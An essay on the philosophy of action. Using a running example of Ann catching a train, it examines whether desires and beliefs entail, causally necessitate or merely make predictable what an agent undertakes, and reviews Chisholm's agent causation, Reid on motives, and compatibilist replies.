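# Whether Desires and Beliefs Determine Action, and How Far Goal-Directed Agents Can Be Predicted

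## What it would mean for desires and beliefs to settle an action

People use desires and beliefs to explain, and often predict, one another's actions. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is milk in the fridge. Philosophers disagree about how far desires and beliefs determine action. On one view, a person's desires, beliefs and circumstances together settle what that person will set out to do. Thomas Reid argued in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788) that reasoning from motives to actions is often highly probable but never certain. Roderick Chisholm argued in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) that no statement about what an agent will undertake follows from statements about its desires, beliefs and circumstances. The same question arises for animals and computer systems, because people also ascribe goals and beliefs to them and try to predict them on that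 basis.

Ann is at home. At this moment she wants to catch the six o'clock train more than she wants anything else, and she believes she will catch it only if she leaves now. She is awake and well, and nothing blocks the door. Does it follow that she sets out?

Whether Ann's setting out follows from her desires and beliefs depends on what "follow" means. Her desires and beliefs might entail that she sets out, causally necessitate it, or merely enable an observer to predict it. Any of these relations can hold where another fails.

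### Entailment, causal necessitation and predictability

A set of statements entails another statement when it is impossible for all the statements in the set to be true and the other false. "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl" together entail "Ann is taller than Carl". Ann's desires and beliefs entail her setting out if and only if it is contradictory to say that she wants to catch the train above all, believes that she must leave now to catch it, and does not even try to leave. No experiment could decide whether this is contradictory, because that depends on what the statements mean.

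One state causally necessitates another when, given the first, the laws of nature leave no alternative to the second. Suppose C states the earlier state, E states the later one, and L states the laws. C entails E if there is no possible situation, under any laws, in which C is true and E is false. Causal necessitation requires only that C and L together entail E, even if C alone does not.

A struck match illustrates the difference between causal and logical necessity. Given a dry match, enough oxygen and a firm stroke against the box, the laws of chemistry guarantee a flame. Yet a description of the same stroke with no flame would be false but not contradictory. David Hume made the general point with billiard balls in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). When one ball rolls towards another, we can conceive without contradiction that both come to rest,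 or that the first rolls straight back or leaps off to one side. Hume argued that cause and effect are distinct events, so we can't discover the effect by examining the cause alone and can learn only from experience which effect to expect.

Describing a cause by its effect can hide this gap. "The stroke that lit the match occurred" entails that the match lit, but only because the description of the stroke includes its effect. In the same way, "the desire that made Ann leave" entails that Ann left. The question about Ann has content only if the account of her desires doesn't already include her leaving.

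An event is predictable for an observer who has the information and the means of calculation to form a reliable expectation of it beforehand. Predictability varies between observers and comes in degrees, unlike entailment and causal necessitation. A clock's owner may not know why it keeps stopping, but the clockmaker in Hume's *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748) sees that the spring has the same force as ever and that a grain of dust has stopped the wheels.

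Determined events can be unpredictable. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that the position of the hand, the force of the throw, the lie of the table and everything else that bears on the cast necessitate how a pair of dice will fall, yet gamblers cannot predict the throw. Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. One rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4, and each number determines the next. But if an observer knows the starting number only to within a millionth, each doubling also doubles the possible error. After twenty steps the error has grown more than a millionfold, and the observer knows nothing useful about where the sequence stands. Even when a definition entails a result, people may be unable to work it out. The definition of pi entails which digit is in the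 10^100th decimal place, but nobody can say which digit that is.

A reliable prediction doesn't show that anything necessitated the outcome. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes when a particular radium atom will decay, yet a physicist can state very accurately what fraction of a large sample will decay in a century. Choices can also be predictable without being necessitated. If Ann were offered either ten pounds or a hundred, with no conditions, anyone would bet on her taking the hundred, even supposing that nothing necessitates her choice. Reid's explanation was that people who are free to choose either way can be expected to choose what pleases them most now or what seems best for them in the long run.

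### Determinism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) defines determinism as the view that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Chisholm used a version limited to action, in which every event involved in an act is caused by some other event.

Determinism is defined by what earlier states of the world and the laws of nature entail, without reference to an observer. Writers often explain it by saying that a sufficiently well-informed being could predict the future, which is a useful picture but a poor definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Determinism* makes this correction in discussing "space invaders", bodies that arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time, as the equations of classical mechanics allow. Saying that nobody could have predicted such an arrival is a loose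 way of saying that no earlier state of the world, together with the laws of mechanics, entailed it.

Determinism also differs from fatalism, though people tend to confuse the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later *Causal Determinism*. A fated event happens whatever anyone does. If Ann were fated to catch the six o'clock train, she would catch it even if she never left home. Under determinism, she may catch it because she leaves in time.

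If determinism is true, the state of the world before Ann sets out necessitates her doing so, but her desires and beliefs alone may not. The full cause may also include how tired she is, or a draught that makes her chair less comfortable. Had these been different, the same desires and beliefs might not have led her to set out. So someone can accept determinism and still deny that desires and beliefs settle action.

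### Desire, belief and undertaking

To desire something is to want it to come about. Hobbes defined desire more physically. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that walking, speaking and other voluntary movements start from motions inside the body too small to notice. He called these motions "endeavour", and he called an endeavour towards the thing that causes it appetite or desire. On that definition, someone who wants the train has already begun, very slightly, to move towards it. The dispute about Ann needs a definition of desire that separates her wanting to do something from her undertaking to do it.

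The strength of a desire is how much the agent wants one thing compared with others. Ann's desire for the train is stronger than her desire to finish her tea if, taking both into account, she wants the train more. We have to be able to say this without first seeing what she does. If "strongest" meant only "the one she acted on", the claim that people act on their strongest desire would be true by definition and uninformative, as Reid argued against his opponents.

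A belief is a state of taking something to be true, with more or less confidence. A false belief can give an agent the same reason to act as a true one, so if the railway has cancelled the six o'clock train and Ann has not heard, she still has the same reason to hurry. Her situation consists of the circumstances around her and what she perceives of them, such as the clock on the wall, the open door, and a telephone that may start to ring.

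An agent undertakes whatever it tries or sets out to do, whether or not it succeeds. Ann may leave at once and still miss the train because a burst pipe has closed the road. Neither side of the dispute thinks her desires and beliefs guarantee that she catches it, since that also depends on the road and the railway. Chisholm first describes his opponents as claiming to deduce what a man will do, then corrects this to what he will "try, set out, or undertake to do". In the medieval terms he uses, whether we can accomplish what we will is a question about the *actus imperatus*, while his own subject is the *actus elicitus*, the willing or setting out itself.

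Ordinary language can report an effort without reporting its result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Michael Thompson's work on action brings out that "I made a salad" implies that at some point there was a salad, while "I was making a salad" does not, since the speaker may have been interrupted. "Trying" works similarly. On one account in the Encyclopedia's *Action*, to say that someone tried is to describe her behaviour by the goal she aimed at, without saying whether she reached it. A woman who does not know that her arm is paralysed can try to raise it, although it never moves.

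Here, Ann "sets out" for the station as soon as she tries to leave, even if the lock jams. Deciding to leave is not enough, because she might decide and then never begin. In everyday speech, she would also have to succeed in getting through the door.

### Two complete descriptions of one agent

Suppose somebody claims to know everything about Ann that bears on what she will do next. This could mean two very different things.

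A belief-desire description of Ann covers only what she wants, how strongly she wants it, what she believes and what situation she is in. It is complete when there is nothing more to add about any of these. A mechanism description covers the physical or computational parts that produce an agent's behaviour. For Ann, these are the states of her nerve cells, muscles and blood, and for a computer system, they are the program and its inputs. A mechanism description can be complete without using the words "want" or "believe".

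Suppose two women have the same desires and beliefs, held equally strongly, and sit in identical rooms, but one slept badly and the other did not. Their belief-desire descriptions are the same unless the bad night changed something that the first woman wants or believes, but their mechanism descriptions differ. If one woman gets up and the other lingers, a determinist would explain this by a difference that the belief-desire descriptions left out. The laws may have fixed what each woman did even though her desires and beliefs did not.

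Much of the disagreement about Ann comes from switching between these descriptions without noticing. The idea that complete knowledge of a person must reveal what the person will do is most persuasive when we are thinking of a mechanism description. If determinism is true, a complete mechanism description of Ann, together with her surroundings and the laws of nature, entails how her body will move. (Someone would still have to show that those movements amount to undertaking to catch a train, though that may not be hard.) The idea that Ann might want all this, believe all this and still sit there is most persuasive when we are thinking of a belief-desire description, and it can be correct even if the first idea is too.

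The lecture in which Chisholm sets out the dispute contains the same shift. The view he opposes starts from a man's beliefs and desires, their strength, the stimuli acting on him and "the state of his body". When he states his own denial, he lists only desires, beliefs and stimulus situation. If the state of the body includes the state of every brain cell, his opponents are reasoning from something close to a mechanism description, and a proof that the shorter list does not entail action would not refute them. They would still need the laws of nature as a premise because, as the match example shows, a bodily state without laws entails no later movement. Chisholm had a separate objection to the longer list. He held that in responsible action the agent causes some event, probably in the brain, that no other event causes.

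### The claims that Reid and Chisholm answer

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid opposed what he called the system of necessity, whose defenders tended to allow that people have freedom over their actions but not over their wills. Hobbes, an early defender, described deliberation as alternating appetites, defined the will as the last appetite before the action, and held that every voluntary action has a necessary cause. He thought the last appetite causes the action only together with earlier causes, and compared it to the last feather that breaks a horse's back, which does so only because of the load already there.

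Hobbes also argued that a sufficient cause must produce its effect, since otherwise something needed for the effect was missing. This is true by definition, so it leaves open whether Ann's desire to catch the train and her belief that she must leave now are ever a sufficient cause of her leaving.

Hume claimed that the same motives always produce the same actions, and that motives and voluntary actions go together as regularly as causes and effects anywhere in nature. He used "necessity" to mean only this regularity and the inference people draw from it. He could not have meant that motives logically entail actions, because he argued that denying a matter of fact never involves a contradiction.

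Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that motives "incline without necessitating". Chisholm discusses a letter of 1707 in which Leibniz imagines choosing whether to go out, and asks whether all his motives, perceptions and circumstances together necessitate the choice. Leibniz answered that they do not, because choosing otherwise would involve no contradiction, but that he is still certain to choose the option his deliberation favours. Chisholm agreed that choosing otherwise would involve no contradiction, but denied that the choice is certain. He held that even given all those circumstances, a person's choice to go out may be causally as well as logically contingent.

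## Chisholm's argument that desires and beliefs do not entail action

In his 1964 lecture, Chisholm described two approaches to the relation between what people want and what they do, one of which he named after Hobbes. The Hobbist claims that if we know what a man believes and feels certain of, what he desires and how strongly, what he desires most, the state of his body, and the stimuli acting on him, we can logically deduce what he will undertake.

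Chisholm himself took what he called the Kantian approach, which combines a logical claim with a causal one. The logical claim is that no set of statements about a man's desires, beliefs and stimulus situation implies any statement about what he will undertake. The causal claim is only that wanting and doing need not be causally connected, meaning that the connection is sometimes missing.

If Ann wants to catch the six o'clock train and believes she must leave now, a Hobbist who knew how strong that desire and belief were, and the state of her body and surroundings, would expect to deduce that she will set out. Chisholm would answer that this conclusion doesn't follow logically, even if she does set out, and that her desires and beliefs may not have caused her to.

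Chisholm drew the logical claim from a theory of moral responsibility, which takes up most of the lecture. He offered no separate proof of the claim.

### The argument from responsibility

Chisholm argued that if a man is responsible for shooting another, there was a moment at which he could have fired and could also have refrained. He would have had no such choice if a second man had forced his hand onto the trigger or hypnotised him into firing. Chisholm thought the same was true if the shooter's own desires and beliefs caused him to fire. He compared a weak-willed man who gives in to a flood of desire to a badly built dam that breaks in a flood. Given the flood and the dam, nothing else could have happened, and the man is no more responsible than the dam. Chisholm accepted that the same reasoning excuses the sinner if, as Thomas Aquinas held, God moves every human will.

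The argument can be laid out in steps:

1. If a man is responsible for what he undertook, he could have undertaken something else.
2. If desires and beliefs outside his control caused him to undertake it, he could not have undertaken anything else.
3. So when a man is responsible for what he undertook, desires and beliefs outside his control did not cause him to undertake it.
4. If a description of those desires and beliefs entailed that he would undertake it, he could not have undertaken anything else.
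5. So when a man is responsible for what he undertook, no description of desires and beliefs outside his control entailed that he would undertake it.

Premise 4 is a reconstruction. In the lecture, Chisholm goes from the claim that desires do not causally determine responsible acts to the claim that statements about desires never imply an act, without a step about entailment. The words "outside his control" reflect his qualification that a man may be responsible for his desires. If he is, there was an earlier time when he could have acquired them or not, and the argument applies to what he did then.

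Chisholm said that no set of statements about desires and beliefs implies any undertaking, but the conclusion covers only undertakings for which somebody is responsible. To reach the broader claim, one would have to add the premise that, for any desires, beliefs and circumstances, a person could have exactly those and still be responsible for what he undertakes. No description of them could then entail an undertaking, because an entailment allows no exceptions. Chisholm did not argue for this premise.

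A thoroughly good man looks like a counterexample to premise 1, because he seems responsible for his good deeds even though his goodness means he could never do anything else. Chisholm took his answer from Reid. An ancient author had praised the Roman statesman Cato as good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. So if Cato deserves credit for his good deeds, he had the power to do wrong and never used it.

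Harry Frankfurt attacked premise 1 in a different way in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In one version of his example, a bystander will make a man shoot if the man shows any sign of deciding not to. The man shoots for his own reasons, and the bystander never steps in. The man seems responsible, although he could not have done otherwise. A defender of Chisholm can reply that the man could at least have begun to undertake something else, but whether he could depends on how early the bystander can act.

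Premise 4 does not hold for entailment in general. "Ben is a bachelor" entails "Ben is unmarried", yet Ben could have married, in which case he would not have been a bachelor. If "Ann's strongest desire" simply meant the desire she acts on, a description of her strongest desire would entail her action, but she would be as free to act otherwise as Ben was to marry. Premise 4 is plausible only if Ann had her desires and beliefs before she acted, whatever she then did, and had no power to have different ones.

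### What "could have done otherwise" means

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their acts even if determinism is true. Chisholm considered an argument for this view that Jonathan Edwards used in the eighteenth century and G. E. Moore in the twentieth. They took

(a) He could have done otherwise

to mean the same as

(b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.

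On this reading, premise 1 can be true, but premise 2 is false. The shooter's desires and beliefs may have caused him to fire even though he would not have fired had he chosen not to. Premise 4 fails too. Even if Ann's actual desires entail that she leaves, it may be true that she would have stayed if she had chosen to, because her desires would then have been different.

Chisholm replied that (b) can be true when (a) is false. Suppose the shooter could not have chosen to hold his fire. It is then no help to him that he would have held it if he had so chosen. To get from (b) to (a), we also need

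(c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* describes clearer cases from his later book *Person and Object* (1976). A man in Providence, Rhode Island, is so afraid of Boston that he is incapable of choosing to go there. Nothing else would stop him, so he would get there if he chose to go, but he can't go. In the reverse case, a man could easily travel to Boston but would end up in New London if he chose to go, because he doesn't know the way.

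Goldman, in *Chisholm's Theory of Action*, gave two answers on the compatibilist's behalf. The first is that "could" has a sense in which (a) doesn't require (c). When we say that a lump of sugar could have dissolved, we mean that it would have if someone had put it in water. This may be true even if nobody could have put it in water. The example shows that "could" has such a sense, but it is doubtful that this is the sense that matters for blame. We excuse the man who is terrified of Boston because he was unable to choose the trip.

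Goldman's other answer is stronger. Even if Chisholm is right that (b) alone does not mean (a), (b) and (c) together might, and (c) might be compatible with determinism. A man with no phobia, who weighs his reasons and would have chosen differently if they had been different, may well have been able to choose differently even though his choice had causes. To rule this out, Chisholm would have to show that every cause of a choice takes away the ability to choose otherwise, as a phobia does. His comparison with the dam assumes this but can't support it, because a dam never chooses anything.

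Peter van Inwagen later gave a more careful argument, which Botham quotes in *Free Will*. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor the remote past are up to us, so our acts are not up to us. This supports premise 2 without any comparison with floods. A compatibilist can still ask whether "up to us" means something stronger than the ability to act otherwise if we had chosen to. Premise 2 therefore remains in dispute, and so does the causal half of the Kantian approach.

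### A shorter argument from distinct events

The logical claim has a much simpler defence. Ann's wanting the train is distinct from her setting out. If an account of her desires and beliefs does not mention her setting out, we can suppose without contradiction that the account is true and that she stays in her chair, so the account does not entail that she sets out. This argument applies Hume's point about billiard balls to motives, and a determinist can accept every step.

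Chisholm later included the same point in his definition of a sufficient cause. In Botham's account of the definition, one event is a sufficient causal condition of another only if the laws of nature guarantee that when the first occurs, the second occurs then or later, but logic alone does not guarantee this. So a Hobbist who says only that desires and beliefs are sufficient causes of undertakings has already agreed that desires and beliefs do not entail undertakings.

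The argument that assumes less still assumes that wanting and undertaking are distinct, so anyone who agrees with the philosopher A. I. Melden that the connection between wanting and doing is logical will reject it at the start. But it doesn't assume that anyone is responsible for anything, and it doesn't depend on what "could have done otherwise" means.

The argument also proves much less than Chisholm wanted. Suppose psychologists discovered a law of nature that everyone with Ann's desires and beliefs sets out when in a situation like hers. The description of Ann would still not entail that she sets out, because that conclusion would also require the law as a premise. But anyone who knew both could predict with certainty that she would set out, and by Chisholm's standards she would not be free to stay.

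Leibniz accepted this combination of logical contingency and causal necessity in his 1707 letter, because he held that nothing happens without a determining reason. Chisholm rejected the combination, so he needed another account of how motives "incline without necessitating".

### Laws of human action

Chisholm concluded that, in one very strict sense, there can be no science of man. He took a science to be a search for laws about which kinds of events cause which other kinds, and he held that some human actions fall under no such law. The logical claim that desires and beliefs do not entail action can't support this conclusion. No description of a struck match entails a flame, yet chemical laws still cover how striking a match causes one. Chisholm needs the causal claim that the laws of nature, together with everything that precedes the action, sometimes leave open what a person undertakes.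 Only the argument from responsibility supports that claim, and it depends on premise 2.

Even if the causal claim is true, psychologists may have plenty to discover. Laws might cover most actions, and the rest might occur with stable frequencies, as radium decay does.

Chisholm's statements on this point are in tension. He wrote that we cannot say that certain desires, beliefs and stimuli make it causally necessary for a man to do a certain thing, because the man may "at times" rise above his desires. But he also allowed that, perhaps more often than not, our desires exist under conditions that necessitate us to act.

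The logical claim is consistent with this concession, because a desire can causally necessitate an action even if no description of the desire entails the action. The remark about causal necessity is harder to reconcile with the concession. If Chisholm meant that no law ever leads from desires, beliefs and stimuli to an undertaking, then whenever a desire does necessitate an action, the conditions must include something else, such as exhaustion or a drug in the blood. If he meant only that such laws do not cover every action, there is no conflict. The words "at times" favour this second reading.

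The concession creates a problem for Chisholm in either case. Goldman pointed out that, on Chisholm's view, people are not responsible for actions that their desires necessitate. If desires necessitate action more often than not, people may lack responsibility for most of what they do, except where they were responsible for acquiring the desires. This is awkward for a theory that starts from the premise that human beings are responsible agents.

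### The official who could not refuse

Chisholm still had to explain how a motive can incline someone to act without necessitating the act. If "incline" meant "cause" and "not necessitate" meant "not cause", the claim would contradict itself. His example was a public official with limited scruples who would never solicit a bribe, but who would be unable to resist keeping $10,000 in cash if he saw someone leaving it behind the garage. Chisholm added that such weaknesses are one reason people pray to be delivered from temptation, and quoted Kant's remark that many who have led blameless lives are only fortunate to have escaped so many temptations.

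Following St Anselm, Chisholm distinguished four ways in which the official might stand to the bribe. He might bring it about, refrain from bringing it about, prevent it, or do nothing to prevent it. Soliciting the money would be bringing it about, and letting the cash lie there for him to keep would be failing to prevent it. Chisholm then stated two abilities that a man might have with respect to any event A that he wants to happen:

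- He can resist the temptation to do something in order to make A happen.
- He can resist the temptation to allow A to happen, that is, to do nothing to prevent it.

A motive *necessitates* if it leaves a person unable to resist making A happen, and *inclines* if it leaves him unable to resist allowing A to happen. The official's desire for money inclines without necessitating, because he can keep himself from asking for the bribe but cannot bring himself to prevent the bribe.

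These definitions are consistent, but they make "inclining" as irresistible as "necessitating." The two differ only in what the man is powerless to resist. Although the official's desire only inclines him, it leaves him no choice about whether to let the money come to him.

The definitions also leave out the most ordinary kind of temptation. Suppose a second official wants the money just as much and finds it hard to refuse, but is able both to refrain from asking and to send the money back. His desire deprives him of neither ability, so by Chisholm's definitions it doesn't incline him. The same is true of Ann if she is able to stay at home. Her wish to catch the train favours her leaving, but she can resist both acting on the wish and letting her departure happen. Leibniz's phrase seems to fit these two people better than Chisholm's official. We could say instead that a motive inclines when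 it makes an action more likely, which is closer to Reid's remark about probability.

Premise 1 also implies that the official is not responsible for keeping the money once he has seen it, unless he could have done something earlier to avoid the temptation or to become a different kind of man.

### Agent causation

Chisholm denied that a responsible act is caused by desires, beliefs or other events outside a man's control. He also denied that it is uncaused, because nobody would be responsible for a shot that was fired without any cause. He concluded that in every responsible act the agent causes at least one event that no other event causes. He called this agent causation, or "immanent" causation, and used "transeunt" causation for the ordinary case in which one event causes another.

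Chisholm takes an example from Aristotle in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. The staff's motion causes the stone's motion by transeunt causation, and the same kind of causation links the earlier events, back through the hand and the muscles to the brain. But only the man causes some event, presumably in the brain. Chisholm said that when we act responsibly, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved", a position that some people reserve for God.

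Someone might object that a man who picks up a staff does nothing to his brain and may not even know he has one. Chisholm replied with Melden's distinction between doing something and making something happen. When the man picks up the staff, he also stirs the air and takes the weight off some blades of grass. He makes these things happen without knowing it, and he doesn't do them in the sense in which he picks up the staff. He might make the brain event happen in the same way. According to *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found this reply inadequate. The only reason to say that a man makes certain nerve fibres fire is that their firing is somehow connected with his trying to raise his arm. The grass example shows that a man can make something happen without knowing it, but not that he, rather than an earlier event in his brain, made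 the fibres fire.

Chisholm thought another objection was more difficult. If no other event in the agent brings about the brain event, A, it is hard to say how the agent's causing A differs from A's just happening. Chisholm answered that A has a cause in the first case, namely the man, and no cause in the second. If this seems empty, he argued, so does the ordinary idea of one event causing another, since it is just as hard to say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened". He even suggested, following Reid, that we get the idea of a cause from experience of our own power to produce effects.

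Goldman objected that Chisholm's answer only repeats that the agent caused A. To say that A is not uncaused is to say that either an event or an agent caused it, and Chisholm has excluded events. Philosophers have tried to analyse causation between events through laws of nature or through what would have happened without the cause, but Chisholm offered nothing comparable for agents. Goldman also found Chisholm's agents anomalous, because they would be the only things that cause an effect when no event involving them does. When a stone breaks a window, some event involving the stone, such as its striking the glass, also causes the break. Goldman took our experience of our own power to be experience of our desires and intentions tending to produce what we want, which is again causation by events.

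Chisholm's comparison with ordinary causation also doesn't explain why an agent acts when she does. If a stone's striking the window caused it to break, we know why it broke then and not an hour earlier. But Ann was in the house all afternoon, so "Ann caused it" doesn't explain why she set out at twenty to six and not at five, or why she set out at all instead of finishing her tea. Her wish to catch the train would explain both, but on Chisholm's account, if she acted freely, that wish did not cause the event with which her action began.

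Later writers tried to restore the explanatory role of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes Timothy O'Connor's proposal, in which Ann's desire can explain her decision to leave without causing anything. It does so if she already had the desire, believed that leaving would help to satisfy it, and caused in herself an intention to leave in order to satisfy it. Critics reply that dry brush explains why lightning started a fire only because the dryness made a causal difference, and that it is hard to see why desires should explain decisions in some other way. Randolph Clarke avoids this problem by proposing that the agent and the agent's recognition of certain reasons both cause a free decision, though the recognition does not make it inevitable. This lets desires and beliefs affect what people do, but it gives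 up Chisholm's requirement that no other event be a cause.

Neither proposal explains why one decision occurred rather than the other. Suppose Leo decides to tell the truth, but until the moment of decision there was a chance that he would decide to lie. Nothing before the decision explains why he chose one over the other, so critics call it luck. Defenders answer that the difference lies in how Leo used his free will, but this only identifies who made the decision and doesn't explain why he made it that way.

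Goldman also raised an objection about future acts. We make people responsible for things they have yet to do, such as washing the dishes before the guests arrive. But Goldman argued that if a man's present intentions do not cause his later acts, he has no reason to think he will do what he now intends. In a 1970 paper, Chisholm had defined intending something as partly believing confidently that one will attempt it. Goldman concluded that a rational person who accepted Chisholm's theory would never intend anything and would see no point in deliberating.

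Goldman's argument works if intentions have no influence on later acts. It is weaker against the claim that they influence those acts without necessitating them. If people who intend to wash the dishes nearly always do so, a man who intends to wash them can be confident that he will, even if he might not. Whether intentions can have this kind of influence depends largely on whether an event can help to cause an act without being part of a sufficient cause of it. As Botham records, Chisholm published several accounts of how one event contributes to another between 1967 and 1995.

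### How Chisholm changed the theory

By 1971 Chisholm was worried that an agent's causing of an event seems to be an event too. He reasoned that if nothing causes it, the man is not responsible for it, so whenever a man causes an event, he must also cause his causing of it. He must then cause that further causing, and so on without end, all at the same moment. Chisholm defended this by saying that ordinary causation has the same feature. If striking a match made a building burn down, he argued, it also made it happen that the striking made the building burn down. Botham, who defends agent causation, rejects the series. Botham argues that to produce the whole event of an agent's causing something, one would have to contribute to its first part, the agent, and a person is not the kind of thing that can occur.

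*Person and Object* and related papers gave a fuller account of "could have done otherwise". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm took two ideas as basic, causal contribution and undertaking. A man undertakes something when he makes one thing happen to try to make another happen, as when he dials a number to make a telephone ring in Los Angeles. He is free to undertake something if there is no sufficient causal condition for his undertaking it and none for his not undertaking it. Something is directly in his power if he is free to undertake it and would succeed if he did. It is indirectly in his power if he can reach it by a series of steps, each of which puts the next directly in his power. He could have done whatever was in his power, directly or indirectly.

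Chisholm included the condition about success because the absence of a sufficient cause is not enough to show that a person could have done something. Suppose nothing yet determines whether a man in Providence will reach Boston, but someone waiting in Chelmsford would freely stop him if he tried. In that case, he could not have gone to Boston, although no existing condition prevented the trip.

Like the definition Goldman offered to compatibilists, this one combines "he would have succeeded if he had tried" with "he could have tried". Goldman hoped to find a meaning for the second part that is compatible with determinism, whereas Chisholm defined it as the absence of any sufficient cause. They agree about most of what "could have done otherwise" means, but disagree about whether a sufficient cause of a man's choice takes away his ability to choose differently.

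Chisholm eventually gave up agent causation as a separate kind of causation. According to *Agent Causation*, Richard Taylor, who had helped him revive the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, gave it up too. In his 1995 essay *Agents, Causes, and Events*, Chisholm wrote that what he had called agent causation is a subspecies of event causation. Botham reads this as a flat denial of Chisholm's earlier view. Chisholm still held that a free undertaking has no sufficient causal condition, and in the same essay he warned against confusing sufficient causal conditions with causes that only contribute to an effect.

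Chisholm's example was a person in the middle of a room who hears a shout of "Fire!" Together with conditions already in place, the shout is a sufficient cause of the person's undertaking to leave. It also contributes to the person's leaving by the northern exit, but nothing is a sufficient cause of the person's choosing that exit over the others. A desire could work the same way. Ann's wish to catch the train might make it inevitable that she sets out without determining whether she leaves by the front door or the back.

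However, Botham shows that the definitions in the essay don't allow this. Chisholm defined a contributing cause as a member of a minimal set of conditions that together are sufficient for the effect, so anything with a contributing cause, including the choice of the northern exit, would also have a sufficient cause. A definition that Chisholm had published in 1986 works better because it also counts an event as contributing if it completes a sufficient cause of something the effect requires. For example, leaving by the northern exit might require being alarmed, and the shout might be enough to cause the alarm but not the choice of exit. Similarly, Ann's desire could be enough to make her look at the clock and get up, and she could need to do both to leave, even if nothing made it inevitable that she would go through the door.

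## Reid on motives and probable prediction

Defenders of necessity in Reid's time argued that motives seem to necessitate actions as physical causes necessitate their effects, since in everyday life people infer both with equal confidence. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, Hume gives the example of a prisoner with no money or influence. The prisoner finds the gaoler's obstinacy as much of an obstacle as the walls and bars, and would sooner work on the stone and iron than on the gaoler. When the guards lead him to the scaffold, he foresees his death as certainly from their loyalty as from the action of the axe. He expects the soldiers to refuse to free him, the executioner to strike, and his head to part from his body. He feels no difference between the voluntary actions and the physical events as his mind passes from one to the next.

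Hume accepted that people sometimes act unpredictably, but he thought these rare exceptions don't set human conduct apart from the rest of nature. An honest and wealthy friend won't stab his host to steal a silver inkstand unless a sudden frenzy seizes him, but an earthquake might also bring down a solid house.

Reid answered in the fourth chapter of *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, one of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man*. His opponents claimed that every deliberate action has a motive, that an unopposed motive determines the action, and that when motives conflict, the strongest always prevails. Reid first explained what kind of influence he thought motives have, then addressed these claims in turn.

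### Motives as advice

Reid granted that motives influence all rational beings, and ought to. But he denied that they are efficient causes, by which he meant beings that have the power to produce a change and exert that power. He thought a motive is something a person conceives of, which can neither act nor be acted upon. He compared motives to advice, which people are free to take or not. Advising someone is pointless if they have no power either to do what the advice recommends or to refrain from it.

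He contrasted this with Newton's law that a change of motion is proportional to the force impressed and in the direction of that force. He argued that defenders of necessity assume a similar law for people, in which every change of action is proportional to the force of the motives. Newton's law holds because matter is inert, so assuming a parallel law for people means assuming that they are inert too.

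Reid is right that what Ann wants, to be on the six o'clock train, doesn't exist yet and so can't cause her to leave. But her desire exists now, and an opponent can say that this desire is the cause. Similarly, the content of advice can't cause anyone to act, but hearing the advice may change what the listener does. Comparing motives to advice describes how motives could influence people without necessitating their actions, but it doesn't show that motives work this way.

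Reid also held that the wiser and better people are, the more they act on the best motives, and that a perfect being does so "infallibly". He thought this was true almost by definition, because a perfect being that does wrong is a contradiction. An observer who knew that a being was perfect, and knew which action was best, could therefore deduce what it would do. Reid still counted such a being as free because it has the power to act otherwise, even though it never uses it. So on his view, freedom alone doesn't make conduct uncertain, and human conduct is uncertain because people are also sometimes foolish or wicked.

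### Two hundred equal shillings

Reid accepted that every deliberate action has a motive if "deliberate" means "done after weighing motives". If it only means "done calmly and with forethought", he thought that countless deliberate actions have none. For example, a man who owes a shilling may have two hundred of them, all worth the same to him and to his creditor. He easily picks one to pay with, although he has no reason to prefer it to the others. Reid thought that denying such cases contradicts everyone's experience. He found it still more ridiculous to admit them but say that the man couldn't pay, although some medieval philosophers had claimed that an ass standing between two equal bundles of hay would starve. That example is now known as Buridan's ass.

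An opponent could say that the man had an unnoticed motive for choosing that coin. Reid called this an arbitrary supposition and compared it to being convinced by an argument one has never thought of.

The man has a motive for paying with a shilling but none for paying with this particular one, so a complete account of his desires and beliefs doesn't settle which coin he hands over. This refutes the claim that motives are the sole causes of action, but it doesn't show that he chose the coin freely. Something other than a motive may have determined his choice, such as which coin lay nearest his thumb.

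Reid also argued that if we can act without a motive, this power, joined to a weaker motive, may outweigh a stronger one. This doesn't follow, because a power to break ties need not be strong enough to overcome a difference. A balance could have a small spring that tips it one way when the pans are level but is too weak to lift even the lightest weight. The shillings example shows at most that people have a similar power to break ties.

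Reid next replied to the claim that a motive with nothing opposing it must determine the action. He said that those who make this claim have to prove it, and that every argument he had seen for it assumed that motives are the only causes of actions. He also pointed out that every language has words for wilfulness, caprice and obstinacy, and argued that if these traits exist, a person can resist a single motive, or even many.

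Words like "obstinacy" don't settle whether motives always determine action, because an obstinate man who refuses a good offer may simply want not to give in, which is itself a motive for refusing. But if Reid's opponent always finds a hidden motive of this kind, the claim that motives determine action can't be tested.

### Whether the strongest motive always prevails

Reid complained that people who thought it self-evident that the strongest motive prevails had never explained how to tell which motive is strongest. The comparison is easy when motives differ only in quantity, as when someone offers a bribe of £1,000 instead of £100. Comparing money with fame, or duty with worldly interest, is much harder.

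Reid argued that if we define the strongest motive as whichever one prevails, then the principle that the strongest motive always prevails means only that "the strongest motive is the strongest motive". An opponent might reply that a motive's strength causes it to prevail, and that we infer the cause from the effect, as we infer which weight is heavier from the pan that sinks. Reid answered that this assumes what it is meant to prove, that motives alone cause actions and the person contributes nothing.

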